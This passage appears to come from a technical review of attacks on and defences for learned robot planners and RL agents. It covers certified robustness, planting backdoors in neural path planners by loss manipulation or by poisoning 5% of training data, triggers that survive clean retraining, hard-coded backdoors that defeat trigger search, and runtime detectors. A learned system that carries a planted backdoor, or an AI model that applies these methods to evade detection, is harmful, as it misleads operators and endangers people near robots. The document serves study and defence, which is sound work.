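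Later work has continued to find weaknesses in defended agents. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) aims, like CAR-DQN, for agents that play well with or without an attack. It cites a 2023 study by Korkmaz, who found that even leading robust agents were sensitive to certain directions of change that don't depend on the particular agent. It also cites a 2024 attack that links its changes over time and lowers robust agents' scores further.

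### What a certificate guarantees

An attack can reveal a weakness, but a failed attack doesn't prove that there is none. A certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size can have a particular effect.

Interval bound propagation can provide a certificate. The evaluator passes a range of inputs through the network instead of a single input. If every input to a layer lies within $r$ of a centre $c$, the outputs of the layer $Wx+b$ lie within $|W|r$ of $Wc+b$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Repeating this for each layer gives a lower and upper bound on every action's score. If the chosen action's lower bound is above the upper bound of every other action, no allowed change to the input can alter the choice.

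For example, suppose an agent scores "right" at 0.90 and "up" at 0.73. If each score can move by at most 0.05, "right" stays at 0.85 or more and "up" at 0.78 or less, so the agent is certain to choose "right". With a bound of 0.10, the two ranges overlap and the choice is no longer guaranteed. There may still be no successful attack, because the computed ranges are usually wider than the true ones.

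*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) instead designs the network so that no score can change by more than $L$ times the largest change to any input value. The highest score then stays highest under every change up to $\epsilon$ if it leads the next by more than $2L\epsilon$. With $L = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1/255$, a lead of 0.008 is enough.

Li and colleagues report the share of frames in which bounds like these prove that the agent's action can't change. In BankHeist, the share was between 97.4% and 99.1% at 1/255 for the four agents trained with bounds. At 3/255, it was 40.9% for SA-DQN, 9.3% for WocaR-DQN and zero for RADIAL-DQN and CAR-DQN. At 5/255, it was zero for all four. Yet CAR-DQN still scored 1,191.0 under PGD at 5/255, close to its normal 1,349.6. Its true worst case lies between what the attack achieved and what the bounds could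 prove, which are far apart at this size.

The certificate applies to one decision at a time and proves only that the decision stays the same, not that it was a good one. If 99.1% of decisions are certified and the uncertified ones occur at random, a route of 50 moves has a 64% chance of being fully certified. One wrong turn may be harmless, or it may take the robot into a part of the map it has never learned.

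### From Atari to robots

Most of these results come from Atari games, where the attacker changes what the agent sees but not the game itself. The best action therefore stays the same, and a robust agent keeps choosing it. Li and colleagues explicitly assume in their theory that the best action stays the same. Adding a wall breaks this assumption, because a robot that keeps choosing the same action will drive into the wall.

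The two kinds of robustness can even conflict. An agent that ignores its input can't be misled by it. Wu and Vorobeychik left out one game, CoinRun, because a single fixed action did about as well as a RADIAL-trained agent at any size of attack. A robot that behaved this way would follow one memorised route whatever its sensors reported, which would make it vulnerable to an added wall. Training the A3C agents to keep their action when an obstacle reading flips from no to yes would teach them to ignore walls.

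The testing method carries over, which means attacking the finished agent rather than its predecessor, using several kinds of attack, and reporting the worst result for each size and each training run.

Some work does deal with moving robots. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds a certified defence to a trained agent while it is running, without retraining it. At each step, the defence calculates the lowest score each action could have if the observation is wrong by up to a chosen amount, then takes the action whose lowest score is highest. For example, it chooses an action scored at 0.80 whose lowest possible score is 0.75 over one scored at 0.90 whose lowest possible score is 0.60.

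*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tests this kind of defence on a simulated robot that has to avoid pedestrians. The robot observes its goal and the other agents' sizes, positions and velocities. The undefended DQN had many more collisions as the attacker's changes grew, and setting the defence to allow for larger errors reduced them. In this task, the size of the change corresponds to how far a pedestrian may be from the reported position. Wu and Vorobeychik consider the method suitable only for inputs with few dimensions, because its bounds become too loose for inputs such as camera images.

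*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a white-box attack that learns which parts of a robot's observation matter most and concentrates its changes there. The "gradient-masked" in the title is unrelated to defences that hide gradients. The attack lowered agents' long-term performance more than earlier methods did, and training the agents on it made them more robust.

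*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) cites a method by Zongo and colleagues for small drones that have to keep a safe distance from each other. The method calculates the harmful change directly from the gradient of the value function. It comes with a theoretical bound on how much performance can drop, which is closer to what an operator needs than a proof about single actions. The 2026 paper adds safety checks during flight, which can complement or replace robust training.

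None of these guarantees covers a wall added to a grid map, but a tester may not need bounds for that case. A three-cell wall fits in only 720 places on a 20 by 20 map, and an agent that always takes its most likely action behaves the same way each time if the simulator is deterministic. Running the agent once on every resulting map that still has a route would prove which of these walls can defeat it. The proof would hold for only one agent, layout and wall size, and the tester would have to repeat the runs after every retraining.

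## Backdoors in planners and the search for their triggers

Testing an agent against every possible three-cell wall can expose accidental weaknesses from training, but it can easily miss one that somebody planted. A delivery robot with a backdoor may get around every wall correctly and still drive to the attacker's chosen address when a small red square appears on its map.

An attacker who uses adversarial maps has to search for a map that makes an already trained planner plan badly. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses a trigger and a behaviour, and trains the planner to produce that behaviour when the trigger appears. Afterwards, they only have to get the trigger onto the map. The trigger doesn't have to block anything. If it lies away from the best route, the cost $c^*$ of that route doesn't change, so none of the damage comes from a harder map. The trigger also doesn't depend on one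 layout, unlike walls placed across a gradient band.

When Xiong and Jagannathan began their work, they knew of no earlier study of backdoors in neural planners. They write a map with a trigger as

$$\mathcal{M}' = m \odot \mathcal{M} + (1-m) \odot \Delta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask $m$ is 1 where the map stays as it was and 0 where the pattern $\Delta$ replaces it.

### Describing the planted behaviour

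To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, the attacker only has to name a wrong label. A wrong route takes more describing, for instance "stay in this area from step 7 to step 20". Xiong and Jagannathan build such descriptions from three conditions, each with a time interval $[t_1, t_2]$ and a region:

- "Reach" requires the path to be inside the region at one step or more.
- "Avoid" requires it to be outside at every step.
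- "Stay" requires it to be inside at every step.

The signed distance $\mathcal{P}(s)$ from position $s$ to the region's edge represents the region, and is negative when $s$ is inside. The attacker can join conditions with "and" and "or". Xiong and Jagannathan test four combinations. Trap keeps the robot in an area, and Misguide sends it to one. Branch makes it visit both regions of one pair or both regions of another. Waste Energy sends it back and forth between two distant regions, visiting each twice. All four also require the path to avoid obstacles, since hitting a wall could stop the robot before it did what the attacker wanted.

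Gradient training needs a number to increase, so each condition becomes a score that is positive exactly when the path meets it:

$$\text{reach} = -\min_t \mathcal{P}(s_t), \qquad \text{avoid} = \min_t \mathcal{P}(s_t), \qquad \text{stay} = -\max_t \mathcal{P}(s_t).$$

"And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. The paper's preprint gives $\max_t \mathcal{P}(s_t)$ for "reach", which is wrong. The table shows why, using three short paths and a circular region with a radius of 1 metre.

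| Path | Signed distance at each step | Reach, corrected | Reach, as printed | Avoid | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the region | 2, 1, −0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Passes beside it | 2, 1, 0.5, 1 | −0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Never leaves it | −0.2, −0.5, −0.6, −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

The printed score is positive for the path that misses the region and negative for the path that stays inside it, so it tests whether a path is ever outside the region.

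An exact minimum or maximum depends on a single step of the path, so the gradient would adjust only that step. Xiong and Jagannathan therefore use smooth versions that take every step into account. The preprint's smooth minimum lacks its leading minus sign. The corrected pair is

$$\min_t \mathcal{P}(s_t) \approx -\frac{1}{\epsilon} \log \sum_t e^{-\epsilon \mathcal{P}(s_t)}, \qquad \max_t \mathcal{P}(s_t) \approx \frac{1}{\epsilon} \log \sum_t e^{\epsilon \mathcal{P}(s_t)}.$$

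With their setting of $\epsilon = 5$, the corrected minimum for the first path is −0.501, close to the true −0.5. The printed version gives +0.501, so a path straight through a forbidden region would count as avoiding it.

Both are probably typesetting errors rather than errors in the experiment. The expression printed for the smooth minimum is the correct smooth score for "reach", and the paper's illustrations show triggered paths going where the attacker wants.

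Even the corrected smoothing can overstate the score for "reach" by up to $\log(n)/\epsilon$ for an interval of $n$ steps, or 0.53 for 14 steps, so a path that stays just outside the region may count as having arrived. This hardly matters on flat maps, where the average path is about 50 units long. But the average path in the paper's three-dimensional environment is only 1.68 units long, and Xiong and Jagannathan don't say whether they adjusted $\epsilon$ or the units there.

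### Two routes into the planner

An attacker who controls the training, such as a contractor or someone who publishes trained models, can add the score $\phi$ of the planted behaviour to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}(\mathcal{M}, \tau) - \lambda\, \phi\big(f(\mathcal{M}', \tau(0), \tau(T))\big).$$

The first term keeps the planner close to the demonstrated path $\tau$ on clean maps. The second pushes it towards the planted behaviour on the same maps, with the same start and goal, when the trigger is added. The constant $\lambda$ balances the two.

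The other method does not require control over training. The attacker computes paths that satisfy $\phi$, pairs them with maps that carry the trigger, and adds these pairs to the training data. The planner then learns the backdoor by ordinary imitation. Xiong and Jagannathan found that poisoning 5% of the data was enough.

Xiong and Jagannathan's synthetic dataset has 95 million training pairs, so poisoning five per cent of it would require nearly five million poisoned pairs. A computer can generate these, but poisoning a public dataset would be harder, because a contributor would have to supply one in twenty of its demonstrations, each ending in an odd place, without anyone looking at them. Xiong and Jagannathan don't report results for smaller shares.

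They tested both routes on their neural versions of RRT ("Sampling" in the table below) and A\* ("Search"). The synthetic maps are 64 by 64 pixels and represent areas of 10 by 10 metres. A second set comes from the Stanford Drone Dataset, overhead video of eight real scenes, and a third is three-dimensional. The trigger rate is the share of test maps containing the trigger for which the path met the attacker's condition. The table averages over the four behaviours, and the last two columns show how much worse the planner became on clean maps.

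| Planner | Maps | Route | Trigger rate | Longer paths | More search steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Synthetic | Loss | 98.73% | 0.77% | 2.63% |
| Sampling | Synthetic | Data | 98.01% | 2.95% | 3.82% |
| Sampling | Drone | Loss | 96.55% | 2.31% | 4.13% |
| Sampling | Drone | Data | 95.69% | 2.75% | 4.62% |
| Sampling | 3D | Loss | 95.55% | 2.99% | 4.03% |
| Sampling | 3D | Data | 94.59% | 3.23% | 2.12% |
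| Search | Synthetic | Loss | 96.16% | 0.53% | 2.35% |
| Search | Synthetic | Data | 96.06% | 0.54% | 2.81% |
| Search | Drone | Loss | 97.05% | 2.72% | 6.86% |
| Search | Drone | Data | 94.44% | 2.75% | 6.12% |

Every trigger rate is at least 94.44% on maps that the planner hadn't seen in training. This is a much stronger result than that of the 2018 attacks on A3C agents, which succeeded on variants of the one map the agents had learned. The result is strongest for the synthetic maps, because the drone maps are small pieces of eight scenes and a test map may adjoin a training map.

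The cost on clean maps is small. Even the largest increase in search effort, 6.86%, amounts to about four steps. A user who downloads the planner has no clean twin to compare it with and would have no reason to suspect anything. (The text of the paper puts the increase in path length below 2.99%, but its own table goes up to 3.23%. The two drone rows for poisoned data also share the same mean and the same spread for path length, which may be a copying slip.)

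A clean planner will sometimes pass through the Misguide region just because the region lies on the way. Xiong and Jagannathan don't report how often this happens, so a control is missing here too. Chance successes are presumably rare for Trap or Waste Energy.

The Misguide backdoor in the search-based planner also worked with a square, a circle or a triangle as the trigger. Trigger rates stayed between 96.93% and 98.51%, so a defender can't rely on trying a short list of likely shapes.

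### Retraining on clean maps

A natural defence against a backdoor is to train the suspect planner further on clean data. Xiong and Jagannathan tried this on planners with the Branch backdoor. Afterwards, the trigger still worked on 85.41% to 89.10% of maps for the sampling-based planner and on 91.33% to 92.14% for the search-based one. The extra training did improve planning on clean maps, where paths became slightly shorter.

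This is to be expected if part of the network is active only when the trigger is present, because that part contributes nothing to the loss on clean maps and training on them leaves it unchanged. Xiong and Jagannathan mention a related explanation, that clean and triggered inputs occupy perpendicular directions inside the network, but they leave the cause open. Some later attacks exploit the effect. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one called INFUSE, which hides its backdoor in the parts of a robot policy that clean retraining changes least.

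Retraining works far better when the trigger is in the data. *TMT* (2026) reports a preliminary test on robot-arm policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A frozen copy of the compromised policy computes actions from the clean scene, and a second copy is trained to output those same actions both with and without the trigger. For three backdoors, the success rate on the original tasks with the trigger present rose from 0.4% or less to between 92.2% and 95.5%, while the success rate on clean scenes changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

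To build such training pairs, though, the defender must already have the trigger.

### Searching for the trigger by gradient ascent

Trigger inversion tries to recover it from the planner itself. As Xiong and Jagannathan set it up, the defender needs the network's weights, a supply of clean maps and a suspected behaviour $\phi$. The search then runs as follows:

1. Choose a starting mask $m$ and pattern $\Delta$.
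2. Paste them onto clean maps with the formula that defines the trigger.
3. Run the planner on the altered maps and compute $\phi$ for the resulting paths.
4. Compute how $\phi$ would change with each pixel of the mask and the pattern, and move both in the direction that raises it.
5. Repeat from the second step until the score stops improving, then look at the mask and pattern.

If a planner has the suspected backdoor, a clear shape should emerge. The mechanics are visible in a single pixel. Let $g$ be the rate at which $\phi$ rises as that pixel of the altered map gets brighter. By the chain rule,

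$$\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial \Delta} = (1-m)\,g, \qquad \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial m} = (\mathcal{M}-\Delta)\,g.$$

If the map has brightness 40 at this pixel, the pattern has 200, and $g$ is positive, the second derivative is negative, so gradient ascent lowers the mask there and lets more of the bright pattern through. The first derivative shows that the pattern can change only where the mask lets some of it through. If the search starts from an untouched map, with $m = 1$ everywhere, the pattern receives no gradient at the first step, but the mask does. Once the mask has fallen at some pixels, the pattern there begins to change too.

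The trigger search resembles the gradient attacks described earlier, since it also changes an input to produce bad behaviour, but it needs a single pattern that works on many maps. Gradient attacks succeed even against networks that nobody has tampered with, and the trigger search might do the same. The objective in the paper has no penalty for a large mask, so the search can repaint the whole map, and enough repainting might steer a clean planner too. A high score is therefore little proof of a backdoor, and the evidence has to come from the pattern being compact and clear.

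### How good the recovered triggers are

Xiong and Jagannathan measure the result by the average absolute difference, pixel by pixel, between the true trigger and the recovered one.

| Behaviour | Sampling, loss | Sampling, data | Search, loss | Search, data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap | 6.82 | 9.13 | 8.15 | 9.19 |
| Misguide | 4.56 | 6.21 | 5.13 | 7.09 |
| Branch | 15.19 | 10.21 | 13.20 | 14.99 |
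| Waste Energy | 10.24 | 15.20 | 11.92 | 19.84 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so these errors are between 1.8% and 7.8% of the full range, and Xiong and Jagannathan take them as a sign that the search works. But they define the trigger as an image the size of the whole map, blank except for a small patch, so nearly all the pixels in the average have a true value of zero.

Take a white trigger of 5 by 5 pixels on a 64 by 64 map. A search that found nothing and returned a blank image would be wrong by 255 on 25 pixels and right on the other 4,071. Its error would be

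$$\frac{25 \times 255}{64 \times 64} \approx 1.56,$$

which is better than every entry in the table. A blank answer would be as bad as 4.56 only if the white trigger covered about 73 pixels, and as bad as 19.84 only if it covered about 319, a square of roughly 18 by 18. Xiong and Jagannathan describe their triggers as tiny. If the average covered only the trigger's own pixels, the same errors would be impressive, but that is not what the formula specifies.

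So the figures can't show that the search found the triggers. An image from one planner with the Waste Energy backdoor is better evidence, because the search produced a clear pattern when it had the correct aim. Measuring the overlap between the true and recovered patches would be a fairer test. An even better test would be to place the recovered patch on new maps and count how often it activates the backdoor.

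A defender can't compute the error without the true trigger, so has to judge the search results by eye. Xiong and Jagannathan ran the search on clean planners, saw no clear patterns, and concluded that the method gives no false alarms. They set no threshold for "clear", and they don't say how many clean planners they examined or how often the method would miss a backdoor. The table covers 16 combinations of planner, route and behaviour. If they had also examined 16 clean planners and found no patterns in any of them, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 17% at the 95% confidence level.

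### Guessing the attacker's aim

Trigger inversion searches for a trigger that maximises the score of a behaviour the defender has specified in advance. When Xiong and Jagannathan searched the Waste Energy planner for the Branch behaviour instead, they found no clear pattern, and the result looked like that of a clean planner. Such a result can therefore mean either that the planner is safe or that the defender searched for the wrong behaviour. Xiong and Jagannathan state that the method works only when the attacker's aim is known.

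Trying every possible aim soon becomes impractical, because each version of an attack needs its own search. If the defender divides the map into 64 squares of 8 by 8 pixels and treats each as a possible target, there are 64 versions of Misguide, 4,032 of Waste Energy and about two million of Branch, even before considering time intervals.

The problem may be less severe for the simpler behaviours, because the scores are distances. If the true trigger draws paths to the top left corner, it also draws them closer to a guessed region nearby, and the score rises even if it never becomes positive. A coarse grid of guesses might then be enough to find a Misguide trigger. Xiong and Jagannathan tested only the right behaviour and an entirely different one. Repeating the search with guessed regions at increasing distances from the true one would show whether a coarse grid is enough.

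A defender could also search without assuming a specific target, looking for any small pattern that greatly changes the planner's path. But such patterns exist for planners without backdoors too, so this search would raise false alarms.

Trigger search has had mixed results in other kinds of agent. Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, tested two such methods on agents trained by reinforcement learning. They measured how well each method separated steps on which a backdoor was active from ordinary ones, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered step looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The two methods averaged 0.714 on three Atari games and 0.718 on four two-player games.

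Guo and Huang then replaced the trained backdoor with a hard-coded if-statement that switches to a separate malicious policy when the trigger appears. The averages fell to 0.500 and 0.503. An if-statement responds to a nearly correct pattern exactly as it does to a wrong one, so an optimiser has no gradient to follow. The attack assumes that the defender can't read the code, where the if-statement would be visible.

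### Triggers that don't fit a mask

The formula with $m$ and $\Delta$ also assumes that the trigger is a fixed patch in a fixed place, which isn't true of several attacks since 2024.

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also uses "reach", "avoid" and "stay", but to describe the trigger, which is a manoeuvre by other cars. For instance, two cars overtake the victim at the same moment, and the victim then swerves left. The attacker needs access to the training data but doesn't have to tamper with the car's cameras.

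At first, a single overtaking car also set off the backdoor. Chen, Feng and colleagues therefore added manoeuvres that nearly matched the trigger to the training data, paired with correct driving, so that only the full manoeuvre would work. To find such a trigger, a defender would have to search over the movements of several vehicles through time. The added training data probably makes this harder, because partly correct guesses no longer disturb the planner's driving.

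In *BEAT* (2025), the trigger is an ordinary object. A household agent told to clean a room switches to the attacker's goal once a knife comes into view. The backdoor in *AttackVLA* (2025) makes a robot policy carry out a whole sequence of movements chosen in advance, similar to the planted routes of Xiong and Jagannathan. *TrojanTO* (2025) adds its backdoor to an already trained model that plans by predicting trajectories, so inspecting the original training data would not reveal it.

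*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test on a real navigating robot. The robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot3, steers by camera and lidar, which measures distances with a laser. An attacker can put a printed patch on the floor for the camera to see but can't control the lidar readings, which differ on every approach. The network therefore receives the same patch as part of a different input each time.

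Three older attacks, which had worked well in simulation, made the real robot perform the planted action in only 11.9% to 57.0% of trials. Huang and colleagues trained the backdoor on many patches from an image generator, varied in angle and lighting, and poisoned the 5% of training steps that most influenced learning. Their attack succeeded in 83.5% of trials against one training algorithm and 76.3% against another. Without the patch, the backdoored robots reached their goals 89.1% and 90.7% of the time, compared with 91.1% and 93.4% for robots without the backdoor.

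The planted actions were simple, such as turning right, stopping or driving straight at an obstacle. Even so, the older attacks' results are a reason to be cautious about the trigger rates above 94% in Xiong and Jagannathan's experiments, where the trigger always appeared on the map exactly as drawn.

### Detection without a known aim

Xiong and Jagannathan left detecting backdoors without knowing their aim to future work. No published follow-up appears to have attempted this for planners that search on a map, but several methods from 2026 do it for game-playing agents and robot arms. These methods monitor for signs that a backdoor has become active instead of reconstructing the trigger beforehand.

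One sign is unusual behaviour. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, record how likely an agent is to take each of its $K$ actions during clean runs, then compute a drift score at every step $t$:

$$D_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{t,1}^2 + z_{t,2}^2 + \ldots + z_{t,K}^2\big).$$

Here $z_{t,k}$ is the number of standard deviations between the current probability of action $k$ and its average in clean runs. A tiny constant added to each standard deviation prevents division by zero. Suppose an agent with two actions normally gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, both are three standard deviations from normal and the score is 9.

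The detector combines the average score over a run with the share of steps with rare scores. It raises an alarm when the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs, so about one clean run in twenty should cause a false alarm. Yu and colleagues found that backdoors in single-agent games spread the scores out, while those in two-player games bunched them together, so the defender needs to know which kind of abnormality to expect.

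When the drift persists, the method replaces the agent's action with the one that was most common at the same time step in clean runs. This may work for a game that always starts the same way, but the usual action at step 40 of earlier journeys is nearly irrelevant to a robot heading for a new goal, and could drive it into a wall.

Guo and Huang's PolicyGuard fits a statistical model to 20,000 clean episodes. The model predicts the final reward and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction, which grows when the agent does something unlike anything in those episodes. PolicyGuard doesn't require the trigger, the attacker's aim or the network's weights. Its average AUROC was 0.856 on the Atari games and 0.859 on the two-player games, and it did no worse against the hard-coded backdoors on which trigger search failed.

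An AUROC of this size still leaves many false alarms. Against a newer attack on Pong, PolicyGuard caught 75.3% of triggered steps and flagged 10.1% of clean ones. At that rate, a clean episode of 200 steps would set off about 20 alarms. Guo and Huang also tested the method against an attacker who knew how it worked and disguised the planted actions as normal ones. The agent either failed to learn the disguised backdoor or became noticeably worse at normal play, although they tested only two games and one kind of disguise.

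Fu and colleagues' TrustVLA searches for the trigger in the suspicious image itself rather than among all possible patterns. It monitors uncertainty inside a robot policy. When the uncertainty leaves its normal range, TrustVLA covers small parts of the camera image, up to about 6% of it, and checks whether the uncertainty returns to normal. If covering a part does this, TrustVLA paints over that part and lets the robot continue. Otherwise it stops the robot safely. All of its settings come from clean runs.

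BadVLA is a backdoor that disrupts whatever task the robot arm is doing. TrustVLA cut the attack's success rate from 100% to between 0.6% and 9.5% on four sets of tasks, and the arm still completed 84.0% to 97.6% of its tasks with the trigger in view. Fu and colleagues restrict their claim to triggers that occupy a compact part of the image. They don't promise recovery from triggers that tint the whole image or from attackers who design their attacks to evade the method.

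A detector that learns what is normal will also flag unfamiliar tasks as abnormal, which matters for any robot that has to go to new places. *TMT* tests this by training its detector, also called TMT, on clean runs of three tasks and then using it to spot backdoors during seven others. The detector monitors the information entering the main part of the network and how each layer's output turns into the next layer's. The table compares it with TrustVLA's detector on the unfamiliar tasks. *TMT* adapted and ran both detectors, and it describes the comparison as post hoc.

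| Attack | Planted behaviour | TMT: caught / false alarms | TrustVLA: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | The task fails | 100% / 0.57% | 100% / 0.57% |
| GoBA | The arm pursues the attacker's goal | 83.43% / 8.57% | 18.00% / 50.86% |
| DropVLA | The gripper opens | 73.60% / 0% | 0.40% / 0.40% |

Of the three attacks, GoBA is the closest to making a planner follow a smooth path to the wrong destination. Each movement looks reasonable, so detectors that look for clumsy or broken behaviour find little to flag. Most of the ten methods that *TMT* compares did badly on GoBA.

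TMT's results on unfamiliar tasks also depend on first detecting the backdoor on a familiar task, which lets it identify the pair of layers with the most abnormal activity and monitor them. The part of the detector that doesn't need this step caught only 15.2% of DropVLA attacks on unfamiliar tasks. That figure is more realistic if the attacker first uses the trigger on an unfamiliar task.

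## Planners that search by gradient descent

Some planners start with a rough trajectory and improve it repeatedly. At each step of planning, the robot computes the gradient of the trajectory's cost with respect to the trajectory, which is how the cost would change if each part moved slightly. It then adjusts every part in the direction that lowers the cost. A well-placed obstacle can make this search fail. If the planner relies on a learned model of the world, the search can also fail without an attacker.

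### An obstacle that spoils the optimisation

In *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, Vemprala and Kapoor attack planners with a hand-written cost. The planner chooses the trajectory $x$ that minimises

$$f(x,a) = w_d J_d(x) + w_c J_c(x,a).$$

The first term penalises undesirable motion, such as jerkiness, and the second penalises coming close to obstacles at positions $a$. The adversary is another robot in the same space. Its position is part of $a$, so its movement alone changes the function that the target minimises.

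The attack tries to make this function badly conditioned, meaning that it curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. Take a cost with two variables,

$$f(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x^2 + k y^2),$$

and start at $x = y = 1$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta$ and $y$ by $1-\eta k$. If $k = 1$, a single step of size 1 reaches the minimum. If $k = 100$, any step size above 0.02 makes $y$ grow instead of shrink. A step size of 0.01 corrects $y$ immediately but reduces $x$ by only 1% at a time, so it takes 459 steps to bring $x$ below 0.01.

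The two curvatures, 1 and $k$, are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The condition number $\kappa$ is the larger eigenvalue divided by the smaller. Vemprala and Kapoor's ideal adversary would take the position $a$ that maximises $\kappa(a)$.

An outsider can't compute $\kappa$ without knowing the cost function, so the attack uses something visible, the angle by which the target turns away from its normal heading. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, predicts this angle for adversary positions not yet tried. Bayesian optimisation then uses the predictions to choose promising positions. This was too slow to run in real time, so the experiments used a shortcut:

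$$\theta_a = \theta_r + 0.5\,\Delta t\, \frac{\partial \theta_r}{\partial t}.$$

Here $\theta_r$ is the target's heading and $\Delta t$ is the time between plans. If the target veers left to avoid a pillar, the adversary moves to the target's left, trapping it between the adversary and the pillar.

Vemprala and Kapoor tested the attack on two planners for quadrotor drones, Loco and Fast, and ran Fast with two solvers. The adversary and the target each had the map and the other's position, and the adversary could not move faster than the target. The table gives results from 100 trials per setting on a map with many obstacles. The "high" setting puts more weight on avoiding collisions.

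| Planner and solver | Collision weight | Success without adversary | Success with adversary | Hit the map | Hit the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loco, BFGS | Default | 98% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Loco, BFGS | High | 99% | 53% | 45% | 2% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | Default | 84% | 11% | 86% | 3% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | High | 100% | 52% | 46% | 2% |
| Fast, SLSQP | Default | 88% | 16% | 82% | 2% |
| Fast, SLSQP | High | 100% | 44% | 48% | 8% |

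When the adversary flew in a random straight line instead, the target reached its goal 90% of the time, so the adversary's choice of position matters. On a sparser map, collisions were rare but the solvers needed more iterations, which alone could cause a drone to fail if it has to finish each plan by a deadline.

The evidence that bad conditioning causes the collisions is weaker. The condition number in Loco sometimes rose very high during attacks. But all three solvers estimate the curvature as they go and adjust their steps to it, so bad conditioning should slow them less than it slows plain gradient descent. With exact curvatures, such a method would solve the two-variable example in one step for any positive $k$. Vemprala and Kapoor themselves suggest that on the crowded map the solvers often got stuck in local minima, trajectories that no small change can improve.

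They also did not use an exact planner to check whether a safe route remained. The target moved at constant speed, so it apparently could not wait for the adversary to move out of a gap. Some collisions may therefore come from a harder map rather than a fooled planner.

### Plans that work only in the model

Vemprala and Kapoor suggest neural networks as one way to avoid iterative optimisation and its weaknesses. Many recent neural planners kept the iterative search, however, and use the network to predict the results of the robot's actions. Such a network is called a world model. An encoder turns the camera image into a compact code $z$, and a predictor $F$ estimates the next code from the current one and an action. The planner chooses actions $a_0, \ldots, a_{T-1}$ so that the last predicted code is as close as possible to that of a goal image:

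$$\min_{a_0,\ldots,a_{T-1}} \lVert \hat z_T - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2, \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = F(\hat z_t, a_t).$$

The network is differentiable, so the planner can search for actions by gradient descent. The calculation closely resembles the basic gradient attack on an image classifier, except that it changes actions instead of pixels and tries to make the model predict success. Because the planner relies only on the model's prediction, it can't distinguish action sequences that lead to the goal from those that the model wrongly predicts will do so.

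Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measured this failure with DINO-WM, a widely used world model. They ran each plan in a simulator and subtracted the model's predicted distance to the goal from the simulated distance. In a maze task, gradient descent steadily reduced the predicted distance but hardly changed the simulated one.

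They found almost no such gap for the cross-entropy method (CEM), which doesn't use gradients. CEM draws a few hundred random action sequences, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats. But Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found the same failure in CEM, which suggests that gradients aren't the only cause. On DINO-WM's Wall task, where the agent has to go through a door to another room, they executed the current plan after every round of the search. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. After 30 rounds, the plans failed on 64 of the 122 problems that CEM had solved at some point.

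The two papers' findings are compatible. Agrawal and colleagues measured the gap on PointMaze, where Tian and colleagues also found that CEM still solved every problem it had solved before. Any search that keeps the plans with the best predictions will favour plans the model overrates, if it can reach any, though gradient descent may find them sooner.

Tian and colleagues traced the errors on Wall to the training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions, so the model underestimates how far an action moves the agent's position. Correcting the positions and retraining raised CEM's success from 39% to 82%. They also found a remedy that doesn't change the world model. A small extra network estimates the total action needed to get from each predicted state to the next, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't add up to that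 total. This raised success on Wall to 76%, but reduced it on some tasks where the planner already worked well.

### Blocking one gradient and keeping another

A long plan brings back the problem of conditioning. If the effect of an early action grows by 10% with each later step, a lower bound on the largest curvature grows as $1.1^{2(T-1)}$ in a linear model. At 50 steps, that is about 11,000 times its value at one step. Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, avoid this by breaking the chain. Their planner, GRASP, treats the intermediate states $s_1, \ldots, s_{T-1}$ as variables that it can adjust along with the actions, and penalises any mismatch between neighbouring states:

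$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert F(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2, \qquad s_0 = \text{start},\; s_T = \text{goal}.$$

In the linear case, the curvature now has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the plan. The network can also evaluate all the steps at once.

The drawback is that the states are now inputs the optimiser can change freely, like the pixels in an attack on a classifier. Psenka and colleagues took states far from the goal and moved them slightly along the gradient. The model then predicted that an action of zero would take the robot to the goal in a single step. An optimiser can use such states to satisfy the equation even though no real movement connects them.

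GRASP therefore blocks the gradient with respect to the state input and keeps the gradient with respect to the action. It replaces $s_t$ inside the network with a copy $\bar s_t$ that has the same value but counts as a constant when the planner computes derivatives. The optimiser can no longer improve a prediction by changing the state input.

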